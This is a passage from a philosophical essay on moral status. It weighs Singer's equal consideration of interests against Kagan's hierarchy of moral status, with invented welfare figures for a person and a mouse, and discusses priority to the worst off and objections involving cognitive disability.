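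The case of Habib's professor is a reason not to rely on autonomy or the moral powers alone when deciding who matters morally. Nobody would think that the patient stopped mattering when he stopped starting conversations. His sensible answers to questions support the view that he kept these capacities and lost only the tendency to use them, but we would not need to check his answers before deciding that it was wrong to hurt him.

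The question marks for the planarian are about facts that experiments might reveal, at least in part, but those for the robot are mostly about what emotion, rational belief and moral understanding are, which more experiments on the robot would not settle.

### Does intelligence make a being matter more?

Even if a being can matter without being intelligent, intelligent beings might matter more. They might have more or larger interests, or the same interest might count for more when an intelligent being has it.

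Singer holds that equal interests count equally, whoever has them. Lee defines two interests as equal when satisfying them would change the welfare of the two beings by the same amount. So if pain makes a man and an octopus equally worse off, it matters equally in each.

Kagan defends a hierarchy of moral status in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He thinks that beings with more sophisticated minds have higher status, and that a given amount of welfare counts more in a being with higher status.

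Some invented figures show how the two views differ. Suppose an injury makes a person and a mouse each worse off by 10 units of welfare, while a painless death would deprive the person of 3,000 units and the mouse of 20. If equal interests count equally, the injuries matter equally, but the person's death matters 150 times as much as the mouse's. If each unit of the mouse's welfare instead counts for only a tenth as much as the person's, the mouse's injury counts as 1 and its death as 2, so the person's death matters 1,500 times as much.

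So one can think that killing a person is far worse than killing a mouse without believing in a hierarchy. A person can look forward to things years away, finish a book, keep a promise or see a grandchild grow up, and she may lose all of these if she dies. But a more intelligent being isn't always harmed more. Singer points out that a captured wild animal may be more frightened than a human prisoner, because nobody can explain to it that it won't be harmed. And if a mouse suffers as much as a person from the same injury, it is hard to see why its suffering should count for less because it is worse at reasoning.

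Kagan's best argument for the hierarchy concerns fairness. Many people think we should give priority to those who are worst off. A mouse's life presumably contains far less welfare than almost any human life. If a mouse's welfare counted as much as ours, we would have to devote a great deal of our resources to helping mice, even if this made some badly off people somewhat worse off. Kagan thinks this is absurd, and that it is absurd because mice have a lower moral status than we do.

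Someone who believes that equal interests count equally could reply that the mistake is giving priority to the worst off. Strict equal consideration conflicts with that priority even among humans, because it does not allow a benefit to count for more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly. Many people will reject this reply because they are more confident that we should help the worst off first than they are about the status of mice. They might instead limit the priority to beings who can cooperate, but then they need to explain why people who cannot cooperate should still get it.

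The hierarchy also has awkward results. It would rank some humans with severe cognitive disabilities below other people, because their mental capacities are no greater than those of some animals. Kagan answers that a being who *could have* been a person has a higher status than an animal with the same abilities that could not, but it is unclear why an unrealized possibility should raise anyone's status. The hierarchy also implies that if aliens were as far above us as we are above mice, an alien's headache would matter much more than an equally bad human one. Kagan accepts that a superior being would count for more, but I suspect most people would think the aliens' theory was self-serving.

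Intelligence may also help determine whom we owe respect. If everyone who can govern her own life has the same claim not to be killed or overruled, being cleverer would not strengthen that claim. A mouse would have no such claim, but its pain could still count as much as an equal pain in a person.
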